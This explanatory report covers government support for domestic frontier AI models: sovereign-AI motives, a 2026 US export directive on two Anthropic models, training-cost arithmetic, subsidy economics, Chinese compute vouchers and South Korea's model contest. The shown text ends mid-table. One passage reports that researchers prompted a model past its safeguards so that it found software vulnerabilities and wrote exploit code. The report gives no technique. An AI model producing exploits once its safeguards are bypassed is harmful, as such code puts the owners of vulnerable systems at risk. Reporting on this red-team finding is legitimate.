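# How governments support domestic frontier AI models without heavy market intervention

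## Why governments want domestic frontier models, and what one costs

Sovereign AI is the usual name for government-backed efforts to keep AI computing, models or data under domestic control. The United States and China have about 90 per cent of the computing power behind the most advanced AI, and their companies developed virtually all of the top-ranked models, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index kept by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Many other governments want a domestic model, but few want to nationalise a developer or shut foreign ones out. They therefore turn to light support, such as grants, computing time, minority shareholdings or open tenders, which leaves ownership, prices and market entry to firms. Heavy intervention means the state owns or controls developers, protects their market or directs what they produce.

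A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. A frontier model is a general-purpose model among the most capable in the world at a given date, so a frontier model of two years ago may no longer be one. Training sets the model's weights, or parameters, which are the numbers (often hundreds of billions) that determine how it turns a request into an answer. Developers train models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once, and call the processing power "compute".

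A developer can train a model from scratch or fine-tune an existing one, which means training it further on chosen data at a fraction of the original cost. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone with the hardware can download, run and modify these open-weight models. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet. A government that rents this access has it only as long as the supplier and the supplier's own government allow. It can keep a model whatever happens abroad if it holds a copy of the weights and has machines to run them on.

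### The motives

CNAS finds that governments want domestic models for four reasons, which often overlap. They want to protect sensitive data and obtain capable systems for defence and intelligence; to attract investment, create jobs and raise productivity; to have models that handle their own languages and norms; and to depend less on the United States or China.

These motives don't all require the same thing. The language motive is the least expensive to meet. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) estimates that fine-tuning an open-weight model for a national language costs single-digit millions of dollars. The economic motive is mostly about using AI, and a firm can become more productive with a foreign model as easily as with a domestic one, provided the firm can rely on continued access.

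Security is a better reason to want frontier models in particular. Woodward and Rogoyski of the University of Surrey argue that access to the best models is becoming part of national cyber defence, because attackers can use advanced AI too. They acknowledge that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched systems, and that much defensive work, like sorting logs or reviewing code, does not need the strongest model available. They worry about a lasting gap in which attackers have better models than defenders.

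Continued access used to be the most hypothetical of the motives. It stopped being hypothetical in June 2026.

### The June 2026 directive

On 9 June 2026 the American developer Anthropic released its two most advanced models at the time, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was generally available. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic released it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

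Three days later, the US government sent the company an order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order barred access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. The order took the form of a licensing requirement, under which Anthropic would need a licence to export, re-export or transfer either model to a foreign person anywhere. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

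Export lawyers call this instrument an "is informed" letter. The government does not publish such letters. The power to issue them was old, but the law and policy journal Just Security called the breadth of this use unprecedented. Graylin and Rosenwasser noted on the legal site Lawfare that the United States had applied export controls to the chips that train AI models, but never before to a model itself. A January 2025 rule would have controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the next administration rescinded it that May, before its main obligations took effect.

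The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was minor, since weaker models could find the same flaws. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion. But who was right hardly matters to a government in Paris or Seoul, because it had no part in the decision.

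Access came back in stages. On 26 June the US government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations, and a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for that model. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on Fable 5, which returned to users worldwide on 1 July with a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce". Anthropic was then still working with the government to widen access to Mythos 5, including for its international partners.

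European politicians from across party lines responded by calling for AI sovereignty, including Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that some governments at the G7 tried to renegotiate a "trusted partners" scheme for access to the most advanced systems.

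Woodward and Rogoyski compare the episode with satellite navigation. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. That possibility was enough for Europe to fund Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. They think the problem is worse for AI, because private firms own the capability and answer to shareholders and creditors as well as to their government.

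An outage of under three weeks, with Anthropic's older models still running, is a good argument for having a capable model that nobody abroad can turn off, but a weaker one for having a frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski themselves recommend a cheaper hedge: keeping lawfully obtained open weights and the machines to run them. They estimate that the machines would cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars for government and critical infrastructure. But open weights could become harder to obtain or use. In July 2026, Washington was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, and Chinese firms or their government could also decide to stop releasing weights.

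### What a frontier model costs

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated training costs from hardware, energy, cloud rental and staff expenses. It found that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 (95 per cent confidence interval: 2.0 to 3.1). This cost is amortised, so for chips it includes only the value that the training run uses up, not the full purchase price. The same team's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024) projected that, on this trend, the largest models would cost over a billion dollars to train by 2027.

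More recent growth has been steeper. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group Epoch AI last updated on 5 November 2026, shows training costs rising by a factor of 3.5 a year. This differs from the 2.4 figure mostly because of the starting year, since Woodward and Rogoyski give 2.4 as the annual rate since 2016 and 3.5 as the rate since 2020. Epoch AI also finds that training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020 and that chips have delivered 49 per cent more performance per dollar each year since 2023. These figures are roughly consistent, since 3.5 times the money at 1.49 times the performance per dollar buys about 5.2 times the compute.

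The cost of a single training run also understates what a frontier developer has to spend. Most of the compute that AI labs pay for goes to experiments, and a large amount also goes to serving customers. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate.

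However, the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls very quickly. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews estimates of how much less training compute developers need each year for the same result, thanks to better algorithms and data. Its best guess is a tenfold reduction each year, with an 80 per cent interval from two to fifty. The interval is wide because labs seldom disclose their training compute, benchmarks stop being useful within a few years, and the error bars on published estimates run from 1.1 to 300. Running a model also gets cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (Thompson, 2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score falls by a factor of about five to ten each year.

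A determined state can always build last year's model, as Woodward and Rogoyski put it, but the leading developers will have built better ones by then.

### A flat budget against a growing frontier

If a government funds a developer that starts level with the leaders, but holds its budget flat while frontier spending grows 2.4-fold each year, how far behind does the developer's model fall?

If a public project's budget matches the leading developers' spending on the first day and then stays fixed, the project falls another twelve months behind their spending each year. After about 32 months, its budget is a tenth of what they spend.

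But this count is too harsh, because the same money buys more each year. A fairer measure is effective compute: raw training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better software. Take Epoch AI's figure of 1.49 for chips and the best guess of 10 for software. The leaders' effective compute then grows by 2.4 × 1.49 × 10, or about 36 times a year. The public project gets only the last two factors and grows about 15 times. At the leaders' pace, a fifteenfold gain takes nine months. The public model therefore makes nine months of progress in every twelve and loses about three. In general, with *g* for the growth in frontier spending, *h* for chips and *s* for software:

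months lost per year = 12 × ln *g* / (ln *g* + ln *h* + ln *s*)

| Yearly software gain | Months lost if frontier spending grows 2.4× | Months lost if it grows 3.5× |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2 | 9.1 |
| 2× | 5.3 | 6.4 |
| 10× | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| 50× | 2.0 | 2.7 |

The calculation assumes that capability depends on effective compute alone, that past trends continue, and that the public developer pays the same price for chips and spends the same share of its money on training. It also assumes, probably too optimistically, that the developer adopts every software improvement as soon as the leaders do. Some improvements save more compute at larger scale. In one set of experiments that Epoch AI discusses, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at a small scale and 26 times less at a scale thirty times larger. If the public developer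 gets a fivefold gain where the leaders get tenfold, the loss rises from three months a year to more than five.

A developer could make up some lost time by training its model on the outputs of a stronger one, a practice loosely called distillation. If that cut the compute it needs by two-thirds, the project would regain a little under four months, but only once.

Chinese models provide a rough check on these numbers. Epoch AI finds that they have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. The same arithmetic also gives seven months for a tenfold spending gap, assuming frontier spending grows 3.5 times a year and software improves tenfold. The match is partly luck, since Chinese labs' budgets vary and some of them have probably distilled from American models. Still, it suggests the method gives the right order of magnitude. By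 the three-month figure, a flat-funded project that started level with the frontier would be as far behind as the average Chinese model in under two and a half years.

### The tools, from light to heavy

No agreed scale ranks the ways a state can help. One can rank them by how much the state ends up deciding about which firms exist and what they do:

1. **Research grants.** The state pays for work at universities or firms and leaves the results with them.
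2. **Computing access.** It gives developers time on public machines, or pays part of their bill for rented GPUs.
3. **Prizes and contests.** It sets a goal and rewards whoever does best, so it begins to choose between firms, though by a test that all of them can see.
4. **Minority equity.** It buys a share in a developer that is too small to control it.
5. **Purchasing.** It becomes a customer, and its orders shape what the developer builds.
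6. **Backing a single firm.** It picks a national champion, one company to represent the country in the industry, and directs money, contracts and political favour there.
7. **State ownership.** It owns the developer, or controls it through a state company or fund.

The steps are not evenly spaced, and the details of a scheme can move it up or down. An open tender that ten firms can win is a lighter intervention than a shareholding in one of them. A grant whose conditions only one company can meet in effect backs a single firm. Publicly built open models do not fit on this scale, because a state-funded institution makes the model and then gives the weights to everyone, including private competitors. Regulation doesn't fit either, because it can cost the treasury very little and still reshape a market.

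### Three ways to compete

What a tool can achieve also depends on how the government wants to compete. Competing on scale means trying to match the leaders' capability by spending about as much as they do on compute, data and staff. Competing on values means trying to win users with qualities such as support for local languages, openness, privacy or cultural fit. Competing on regulation means using legal rules to make compliance an advantage for domestic firms or to get foreign firms to adopt the domestic standard.

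A country without a frontier budget that competes on scale has to hope that clever engineers can make up for missing compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) mostly rejects this hope. The essay considers a lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute, though many labs have less. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Such a lab would struggle to out-invent the leaders, because inventing takes experiments, experiments take compute, and the leaders can pay researchers more. It could copy their ideas, but the leaders can copy too, and they gain further ground during the months a new training run takes. Distillation helps most because it favours the follower, and the essay's guess is that it can shrink a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it. But a leading lab can prevent distillation by keeping its best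 model to itself or offering it only to chosen customers.

The paper acknowledges that the evidence is thin and does not rule out a breakthrough that changes the picture. Even so, its argument casts doubt on any light-support scheme that promises parity on a small budget, because a follower needs a technique that helps it more than it helps the leaders, and most techniques help both.

Competition on values takes much less money, because the developer only needs the model that certain users prefer, not the best model in the world. The weak point is demand, because a model that works well in the national language still has to beat a foreign frontier model that may be nearly as good in that language and better at everything else. Competition on regulation requires a market so large that foreign firms would rather comply than leave.

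### What governments have paid for so far

The best available count of national efforts is the CNAS index. To be included, a project outside the United States and China must have material government support, meaning both a documented instrument (such as a law or contract) and an actual contribution. It must also have an explicit aim of treating domestic AI capacity as a strategic asset, and involve substantive AI infrastructure, models or data. Where the budget is public, the government's share must be at least $2 million for infrastructure or $250,000 for models and data. CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), the methodology document, excludes purely regulatory frameworks and contracts that mainly buy off-the-shelf commercial AI, so the figures omit competition on regulation and much of what governments do as customers.

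By mid-2026 the index held 184 projects in 67 countries, up from one project in January 2023, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). Infrastructure makes up 59 per cent of the projects, models 32 per cent and data 9 per cent. Infrastructure's share is growing, and it accounted for 80 per cent of the projects governments added in the first half of 2026. Forty per cent of the countries back only one project.

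Most countries with a model project adapt someone else's model. The index page counts about 63 model projects, of which 21, or a third, are models that developers trained from scratch. The CNAS commentary published the same week gives the share as about 40 per cent. Either way, the number has roughly doubled every year, and CNAS attributes the growth to fear of losing access to foreign providers. All of these models lag far behind the frontier. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, while the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. South Korea's A.X K1 is among the larger ones, at 519 billion. Some of the smaller models are nonetheless in use, such as Switzerland's Apertus, which one canton adapted to translate confidential documents.

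Many of these projects rely on American suppliers. More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve a US company. NVIDIA supplies GPUs for 45 per cent of infrastructure projects. Of the 25 model projects that name the model they build on, 14 use Llama, from the American company Meta. The owner of a national data centre that runs on American chips doesn't need American cloud companies, but still depends on American chip exports, which the US government has restricted for far longer than it has restricted models.

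The money is much more concentrated than the projects. CNAS finds that the ten largest spenders account for roughly 90 per cent of disclosed investment, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan for nearly two-thirds. Outside the top ten, a country's disclosed total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars, which is less than Anthropic spent on compute in an average week of the third quarter of 2026. These totals probably overstate what governments have actually spent. CNAS warns that they combine announced plans, signed contracts and money already spent, and that the underlying documents do not consistently distinguish between them.

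## What economic theory says about subsidising AI developers

Economists generally want a government to identify a market failure before it subsidises an industry. A market failure is a reason why firms and investors, acting in their own interests, produce less of something than would be best for everyone. Three market failures could justify helping AI developers, though each has a weakness as an argument for helping domestic developers specifically.

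### Why markets might underfund a domestic developer

A developer pays for its own experiments, but its rivals learn from the results too, so it runs fewer experiments than would be best for the industry as a whole. Knowledge spreads widely in AI. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Qwen, the open-weight models of the Chinese company Alibaba. DeepSeek, a rival Chinese developer, built one of its own models on a Qwen model.

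The benefits of AI research also spill over to other countries. A small country that subsidises open research pays the full cost but gets only a small share of the benefit, while it can use most of the research that other countries fund without paying for it. Spillovers are therefore a good argument for somebody to fund AI research, but a much weaker one for any particular country to do so. The main exception is know-how that people carry with them, as when engineers who have trained a large model later join other local firms.

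The second argument is that capital markets underfund long, risky projects because investors can't easily judge them and want their money back sooner than such projects can return it. This is hard to believe of AI in general, given how much the leading developers spend. It is more plausible in countries with few large technology investors. Even there, an investor who turns down a national developer may expect it to lose to American and Chinese competitors, which is not a market failure. In that case, a subsidy is justified only if the government knows something that investors don't or values a benefit that they can't sell.

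Security of supply is the best candidate for a benefit that would justify subsidising domestic AI developers. A hospital that relies on a foreign model considers its own losses if access stops, but not the losses of everyone who relies on the hospital. Its supplier has no reason to consider them either. Replacing a supplier also takes time. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) makes this point about chips, where export restrictions hurt immediately because buyers cannot qualify alternative suppliers quickly. But the argument supports having alternatives, and not all of them have to be domestic. Woodward and Rogoyski advise organisations to spread their AI use over at least two independent suppliers, preferably in different countries, with one open-weight model as a fallback.

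### The objections, and China's city vouchers

The usual objections to subsidies are that officials choose badly, that the firms receiving the money come to control the programme, and that the state pays for things firms would have done anyway. Chinese cities' computing vouchers are a useful test of these objections because their rules are public and they interfere with the market about as little as government support can. India and Japan also subsidise computing.

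A computing voucher pays part of a firm's bill for rented GPUs. FPRI's *From Vouchers to Visas* (2025) puts the typical value at $140,000 to $200,000. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan ($84 million) of vouchers covering up to 30 per cent of the rent, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to expand AI application by subsidizing computing power, LLMs, and more* (2025). Beijing E-Town, a development zone in the capital, offers 100 million yuan a year. It covers up to 30 per cent of the rent, with a limit of 20 million yuan (about $2.8 million) per firm, according to Beijing E-Town's *经开区2026年上半年“算力券”办事指南* (2026). Shenzhen covers up to half of the bill, or 60 per cent for start-ups, with a limit of 10 million yuan per firm, according to Shenzhen Science and Technology Innovation Bureau's *深圳市科技创新局2026年度第一批深圳市训力券兑现项目申请指南* (2026).

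None of this is enough to pay for a frontier model. Shenzhen's annual budget of 500 million yuan is less than Anthropic spent on computing in an average day in the third quarter of 2026.

The main attraction of a fixed-rate voucher is that it leaves officials little to choose. But they still make choices when they set the eligibility rules. The Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology's *算力券政策申报说明*, which sets the 2026 rules for Beijing's separate city-wide scheme, lists world models, robots and AI for science among the topics it favours for one group of research institutes. These may be the right topics, but the bureau's officials don't lose money if they aren't.

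Capture is harder to see from outside. The previous year's rules, Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology's *算力券补贴申报说明* (2025), required model developers to have at least 80 million yuan (about $11 million) of computing in the project, which only large developers could meet. Large firms may have shaped the scheme, or officials may just have preferred to process a few big applications. The schemes do require the GPU supplier to be unrelated to the renter, which guards against a cruder abuse in which a firm inflates a bill from its own affiliate.

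The third objection is the strongest here. In September 2026, E-Town took applications for GPU rent that firms had run up between January and June. Beijing's 2025 scheme was backdated to May 2024. Firms that expected the voucher may have rented more because of it, and the others received a windfall. Even a subsidy that works can cost more than the extra computing it produces. Suppose a city pays 30 per cent of all GPU rent and firms respond by renting 10 per cent more. Every 100 yuan of rent they would have run up anyway becomes 110, so the city pays 33 yuan for 10 yuan of extra computing.

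### Who gains from a subsidy

A government decides who receives a subsidy, but prices then adjust, and someone else may end up with the gain. Economists call the final division the subsidy's incidence. In a competitive market the buyers' share is

buyers' share = supply elasticity / (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

where an elasticity is the percentage by which the quantity changes when the price changes by one per cent. If suppliers can easily add more, buyers keep most of the subsidy. If supply is fixed, the elasticity is zero and buyers keep nothing, because they bid against each other with the voucher money until the rent has risen by the full amount.

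China's GPU market has at times been close to the second case. In a Financial Times report excerpted in OODA Loop's *China offers AI computing vouchers to its underpowered start-ups*, Charlie Chai, an analyst at 86Research, said that vouchers would help with cost but not scarcity. When supply is fixed, a subsidy for renters in a single city can still help them, partly by letting them outbid renters elsewhere. A subsidy for every renter in the country loses that advantage.

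The formula does not work when a seller is large enough to set its own prices, as leading AI developers are. The two models below deal with that case.

### A subsidy on the provider's computing costs

Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, study one provider of a foundation model and two firms that adapt it. Their example is the legal assistants that Harvey and Thomson Reuters have built on OpenAI's models. Events happen in this order:

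1. The provider sets a fine-tuning price per unit of data and an inference price per customer query.
2. Each firm decides how much data, *V*, to prepare and send for fine-tuning. Each unit of data raises the quality of its product by one unit.
3. The firms set their product prices, and customers buy more from a firm with a better or cheaper product.

Fine-tuning on *V* units of data costs the provider *cV*² in computing, and preparing the data costs the firm *aV*², so each extra unit costs more than the last.

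Suppose the government pays a proportion *x* of the computing cost, leaving the provider to pay (1 − *x*)*cV*². Each extra unit of data then costs the provider less to process. More data also improves the firms' products, which brings in more customers and more queries that the provider can charge for. The provider therefore lowers the fine-tuning price to attract data. The firms send more, quality rises, and consumers always gain.

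Whether they gain more than the government spends is another matter, because the government pays on all the data, including what the firms would have sent anyway. Qian and colleagues prove that a subsidy can pass this test only if *c* + 2*a* is below a threshold. When computing or data preparation is expensive, even subsidised firms add little data, so consumers get little for the money. The rate matters too. Above a certain *x*, firms fine-tune so much that the bill outgrows the benefit. (Two passages in the paper's policy discussion have the cost condition backwards and recommend subsidies where costs are high.)

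The threshold depends on how strongly the two firms compete, and the general formula is messy, but the model can be solved by hand if they don't compete at all. In that case, if *C* = *c* + 2*a* and the unadapted model has a quality of zero, each firm sends *V* = 1/(4*C* − 2) units of data and sells *CV* units of its product. Lowering *C* by a small amount *δ* costs the government 2*V*²*δ* and gives consumers 4*CV*²*δ*/(4*C* − 2). The gain to consumers is larger than the cost to the government exactly when *C* is below 1.

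The table shows results for E-Town's rate and Shenzhen's two rates, using *c* = 0.2 and *a* = 0.3, so *C* = 0.8. Because the costs are invented, the table cannot show whether Shenzhen really pays too much.

| Subsidy rate | Fine-tuning price | Consumers' gain | Public outlay | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.167 | – | – | – |
| 30% | 0.146 | 0.150 | 0.130 | +0.020 |
| 50% | 0.125 | 0.321 | 0.313 | +0.009 |
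| 60% | 0.111 | 0.448 | 0.463 | −0.015 |

If computing costs three times as much (*c* = 0.6), even the 30 per cent subsidy fails the test, with a gain of 0.057 for an outlay of 0.083. Subsidies therefore become easier to justify by this measure as computing gets cheaper.

However, the test ignores profits, and every subsidy tried here passes if they are counted. The provider's profit always rises with the subsidy. For a very small subsidy, it rises by exactly as much as the government pays, so the provider in effect keeps the money and the consumers' gain is additional. The firms' profits usually rise too, but they can fall if computing is expensive, since the provider may charge more for inference once the firms' products improve. In the 30 per cent row above, the provider gains 0.104, the firms 0.039 and consumers 0.150, which together come to more than twice the outlay. Whether a government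 thinks profits should count is likely to depend on whether the provider is domestic.

### A subsidy on model use

Xu and colleagues consider a subsidy paid to the user of a model for each unit of use. Beijing E-Town has a similar scheme, called "model vouchers", which repays up to half of what a firm spends on model services, according to the zone's *2026年上半年人工智能“模型券”办事指南* (2026). In July 2026 the zone opened a platform that deducts the subsidy at purchase, at rates of up to 65 per cent, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing E-Town Launches Real-Time Subsidy Platform for Model Vouchers* (2026).

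In the first of two periods, an incumbent developer sells its model to a deployer, a company that adapts it into an application. The incumbent chooses a high or low licence fee and how open to make the model. Openness covers anything that makes adaptation cheaper, from documentation to downloadable weights. In the second period, an entrant offers a rival model at the low fee.

Two forces decide whether the deployer stays. Experience with the incumbent's model makes it cheaper to go on adapting that model, and the deployer gains more experience the more its application is used. But the incumbent's openness also helps the deployer adapt the entrant's model, since published tools and designs work for both. The deployer stays if

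*k* × first-period use ≥ first-period openness

where *k* measures how fast it learns. This leaves the incumbent with three sensible strategies. In "Harvest" it charges the high fee, opens the model fully and lets the deployer leave. In "Defend" it charges the high fee but restricts openness so that the deployer stays. In "Dominate" it charges the low fee, which encourages so much use and learning that it can afford to be more open than under Defend. The incumbent chooses Harvest when learning is weak, and moves to Defend and then Dominate as it gets stronger.

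A subsidy increases use under all three strategies, and an incumbent earns more from each extra unit of use when it charges the high fee. The subsidy therefore makes the low fee less attractive. An incumbent that only just preferred Dominate switches to Defend. It raises its fee by more than the subsidy and makes the model less open. The deployer then pays more per unit than it did without the subsidy, and its adaptation costs also rise.

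The table uses one of the paper's sets of parameters to compare two deployers that differ only in how fast they learn. The two possible fees are 0.8 and 2.5, and the government pays 0.5 per unit of use. That is 62.5 per cent of the low fee, close to E-Town's maximum.

| | *k* = 0.185, no subsidy | *k* = 0.185, subsidy | *k* = 0.22, no subsidy | *k* = 0.22, subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-period fee | 0.8 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
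| Deployer pays, after subsidy | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| First-period openness | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.86 | 1.07 |
| Total use, both periods | 12.0 | 10.2 | 13.7 | 17.0 |
| Incumbent's profit | 9.6 | 11.7 | 10.9 | 13.6 |
| Deployer's profit | 25.2 | 22.2 | 28.7 | 40.0 |
| Benefit to end users | 42.8 | 35.2 | 55.2 | 85.8 |
| Public outlay | 0 | 5.1 | 0 | 8.5 |

When *k* is 0.185, the government spends 5.1, which leaves the incumbent 2.1 better off, the deployer 3.0 worse off and end users 7.5 worse off. When *k* is 0.22, the incumbent keeps its low fee and everyone gains.

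At these parameters, the bad case occurs only when *k* is between about 0.180 and 0.187, out of a range from zero to about 0.255. When *k* is between roughly 0.050 and 0.066, the subsidy moves the incumbent from Defend to Harvest. The incumbent then opens its model fully, and both developers, the deployer and end users all gain. Elsewhere the incumbent doesn't change its strategy and the deployer keeps the whole subsidy, partly because the analysis allows only two fees. A real developer could raise its price a little, and would probably take some of the subsidy in many more cases but do less damage in each.

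A percentage subsidy like E-Town's might restrain the incumbent even less than a fixed subsidy per unit. When the government pays half the bill, it also pays half of any price increase, until the firm reaches its cap of 5 million yuan a year. Xu and colleagues point out that a rule against raising fees would not fully solve the problem, because the incumbent could still make its model less open.

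### What changes for a national programme

Both economic models take the foundation model as given. Qian and colleagues fix its basic quality and count only the computing used for fine-tuning, while Xu and colleagues leave out research spending and differences in capability. A subsidy in these models can increase the use of an existing foundation model or improve how it is adapted, but it cannot create a new one, which is the aim of most national programmes. Both also assume that computing is available at a known cost. If GPUs are scarce, part of the subsidy goes to whoever owns or makes them, which for most countries means American companies.

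The economic models also leave out foreign competition. The provider in the first has no rivals, and the incumbent in the second has none until the second period. A national developer has to compete with stronger foreign AI models from the start. That limits how much it can charge, so it may pass on more of a subsidy than the incumbent in the example did. It may also find few customers at any price.

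Neither model includes any benefit from having a domestic supplier, which is their most important omission. The first leaves the provider's profit out of its test, wherever the provider is based, and the second counts every developer's profit equally. If the incumbent in the worked example is American and the South Korean or French government pays the subsidy, the 2.1 that the incumbent gains leaves the country, which makes the bad case worse. If the domestic developer is the entrant, the government might welcome a subsidy that moves the deployer to it, even if users are somewhat worse off.

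*Sovereign AI* (2025) models a planner who maximises sovereignty. In its model, sovereignty depends on several ingredients, including data, computing and control over models, and a country can hardly control its models if its data or computing lag behind. If that assumption is right, subsidising a developer that trains on rented foreign computers gives a country less independence than it appears to.

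A cost-benefit test can include the value of protection against losing access to foreign models. That value is the yearly chance of losing access, multiplied by the loss that a domestic supplier would prevent and by how much the programme raises the chance that such a supplier exists. The programme is worthwhile if this value exceeds its yearly cost, net of any other domestic benefits. For example, if a programme has a net cost of $100 million a year and makes a usable domestic supplier 20 percentage points more likely, and the yearly chance of a serious cut-off is 5 per cent, the supplier would have to prevent $10 billion of losses per cut-off for the programme to break even. A long cut-off of every leading model might well cost a large economy that much, but an outage as short and limited as the one in June 2026 probably would not. A government that already has open weights and the hardware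 to run them should count only the losses that this fallback would not have prevented.

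## South Korea's funded contest between developers

In June 2025 South Korea launched the Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project, a contest in which the government gives developers GPUs and data and drops the weakest at each stage. Unlike China's computing vouchers, the contest concentrates support on a few firms and aims to produce new foundation models. The target was a model with at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026).

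### How the contest works

The Ministry of Science and ICT began with five teams, each a consortium led by one developer. Of the lead developers, LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Naver Cloud belong to three of the country's largest business groups, NC AI comes from a video game company, and Upstage is a start-up. The ministry planned to cut the five teams to two over three evaluations and support the remaining two until the end of 2027, as 이 reports in *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다* (2026). This lets the ministry stop supporting a team that falls behind, which is harder for a government that has paid a grant in advance.

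Most of the support is computing power. Each team had about 768 NVIDIA B200 GPUs in the first half of 2026, and the remaining teams get about 1,000 each in the second half. Choi Dong-won, the ministry official responsible for AI infrastructure, put the rental value at about 40 billion won ($30 million) per team for six months, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*. That is just under $7 an hour for each GPU. Going from 768 to 1,000 GPUs in half a year equals growth of about 1.7 times a year, which is slower than the growth in leading developers' spending.

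The 95 per cent target is measured against the newest global models of the previous six months, so it rises as they improve. It is also vague, because it depends on the test. If the leading model gets 96 per cent of the questions right, a model that gets 92 per cent meets the target while making twice as many mistakes. On a new and harder test, the same two models could be much further apart. Ryu Je-myung, the second vice minister of science, has since said that he wants a more concrete target than a percentage of frontier performance for the government's next project.

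### The first cut, and what counts as training from scratch

The ministry had planned to drop one team in its first evaluation, in January 2026, but dropped two. NC AI had the lowest score. Naver Cloud scored well enough to continue, but the ministry disqualified it because part of its model came from China.

The disputed part was the vision encoder, which turns an image into numbers that a language model can process. Naver had taken it from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, including the trained weights. The company argued that the encoder was a standard component and that it had built the system's central language model itself. Other teams faced accusations in the same weeks. The head of another Korean AI company alleged that Upstage had derived its model from one by China's Zhipu AI, because some of their parameters looked so similar. Upstage opened its training records to outside inspection, and the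 accuser apologised. Critics of SK Telecom pointed to similarities between its model's design and DeepSeek's.

The ministry decided that a team could use a published architecture, meaning the plan of a model's layers and connections, but had to train the weights itself from scratch. It therefore accepted a resemblance to DeepSeek's design but rejected Naver's encoder, which did not meet the training requirement.

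This rule is stricter than security of supply requires. Nobody abroad can switch off an encoder that Naver has already downloaded, and Naver could replace it later if Alibaba stopped publishing new ones. The rule makes more sense as a test of know-how, since a team that has trained every part of a model can presumably do it again. Know-how is also a spillover that mostly stays in the country.

After two teams were dropped, the ministry changed its original rules to let another team compete for the vacant place. Lee (2026) reports in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* that this change also drew criticism. The place went to Motif Technologies, a start-up with a small research staff.

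### A.X K1

SK Telecom's A.X K1 is an example of what a team could produce in the first stage. The company presented it in Seoul on 30 December 2025, less than five months after the ministry picked the five teams.

A.X K1 is a mixture-of-experts model with 519 billion parameters. It contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a small routing network selects a few of them to process each token (a word or part of one). Only about 33 billion parameters are active at a time, so the model needs about as much computation per token as a far smaller one. The machines that run it still need enough memory for all 519 billion.

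SK Telecom trained the model on roughly 10 trillion tokens. Training takes about six arithmetic operations for each active parameter and each token, so the total is about

6 × 33 billion × 10 trillion ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ operations

A thousand NVIDIA H200 GPUs, an earlier generation than the B200, would finish the main training run in about two months if they worked at 40 per cent of their peak speed. This estimate leaves out experiments and the later stages of training. Still, a team with about a thousand GPUs, roughly what the contest provides, could probably train a model of this size.

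The company released the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, modify and sell the model, so foreign companies can use it as freely as Korean ones.

### The August 2026 evaluation

In August 2026 the ministry evaluated a new model from each of the four teams: Motif 3 from Motif, Solar Open2 from Upstage, A.X K2 from SK Telecom and K-EXAONE 2.0 from LG. On 18 August the ministry announced that Motif had been eliminated. It published averages and gaps but no team's individual score, as Lee reports in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026).

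| Category | Points available | Average of the four teams | Gap between first and last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 40 | 22.5 | 4.0 |
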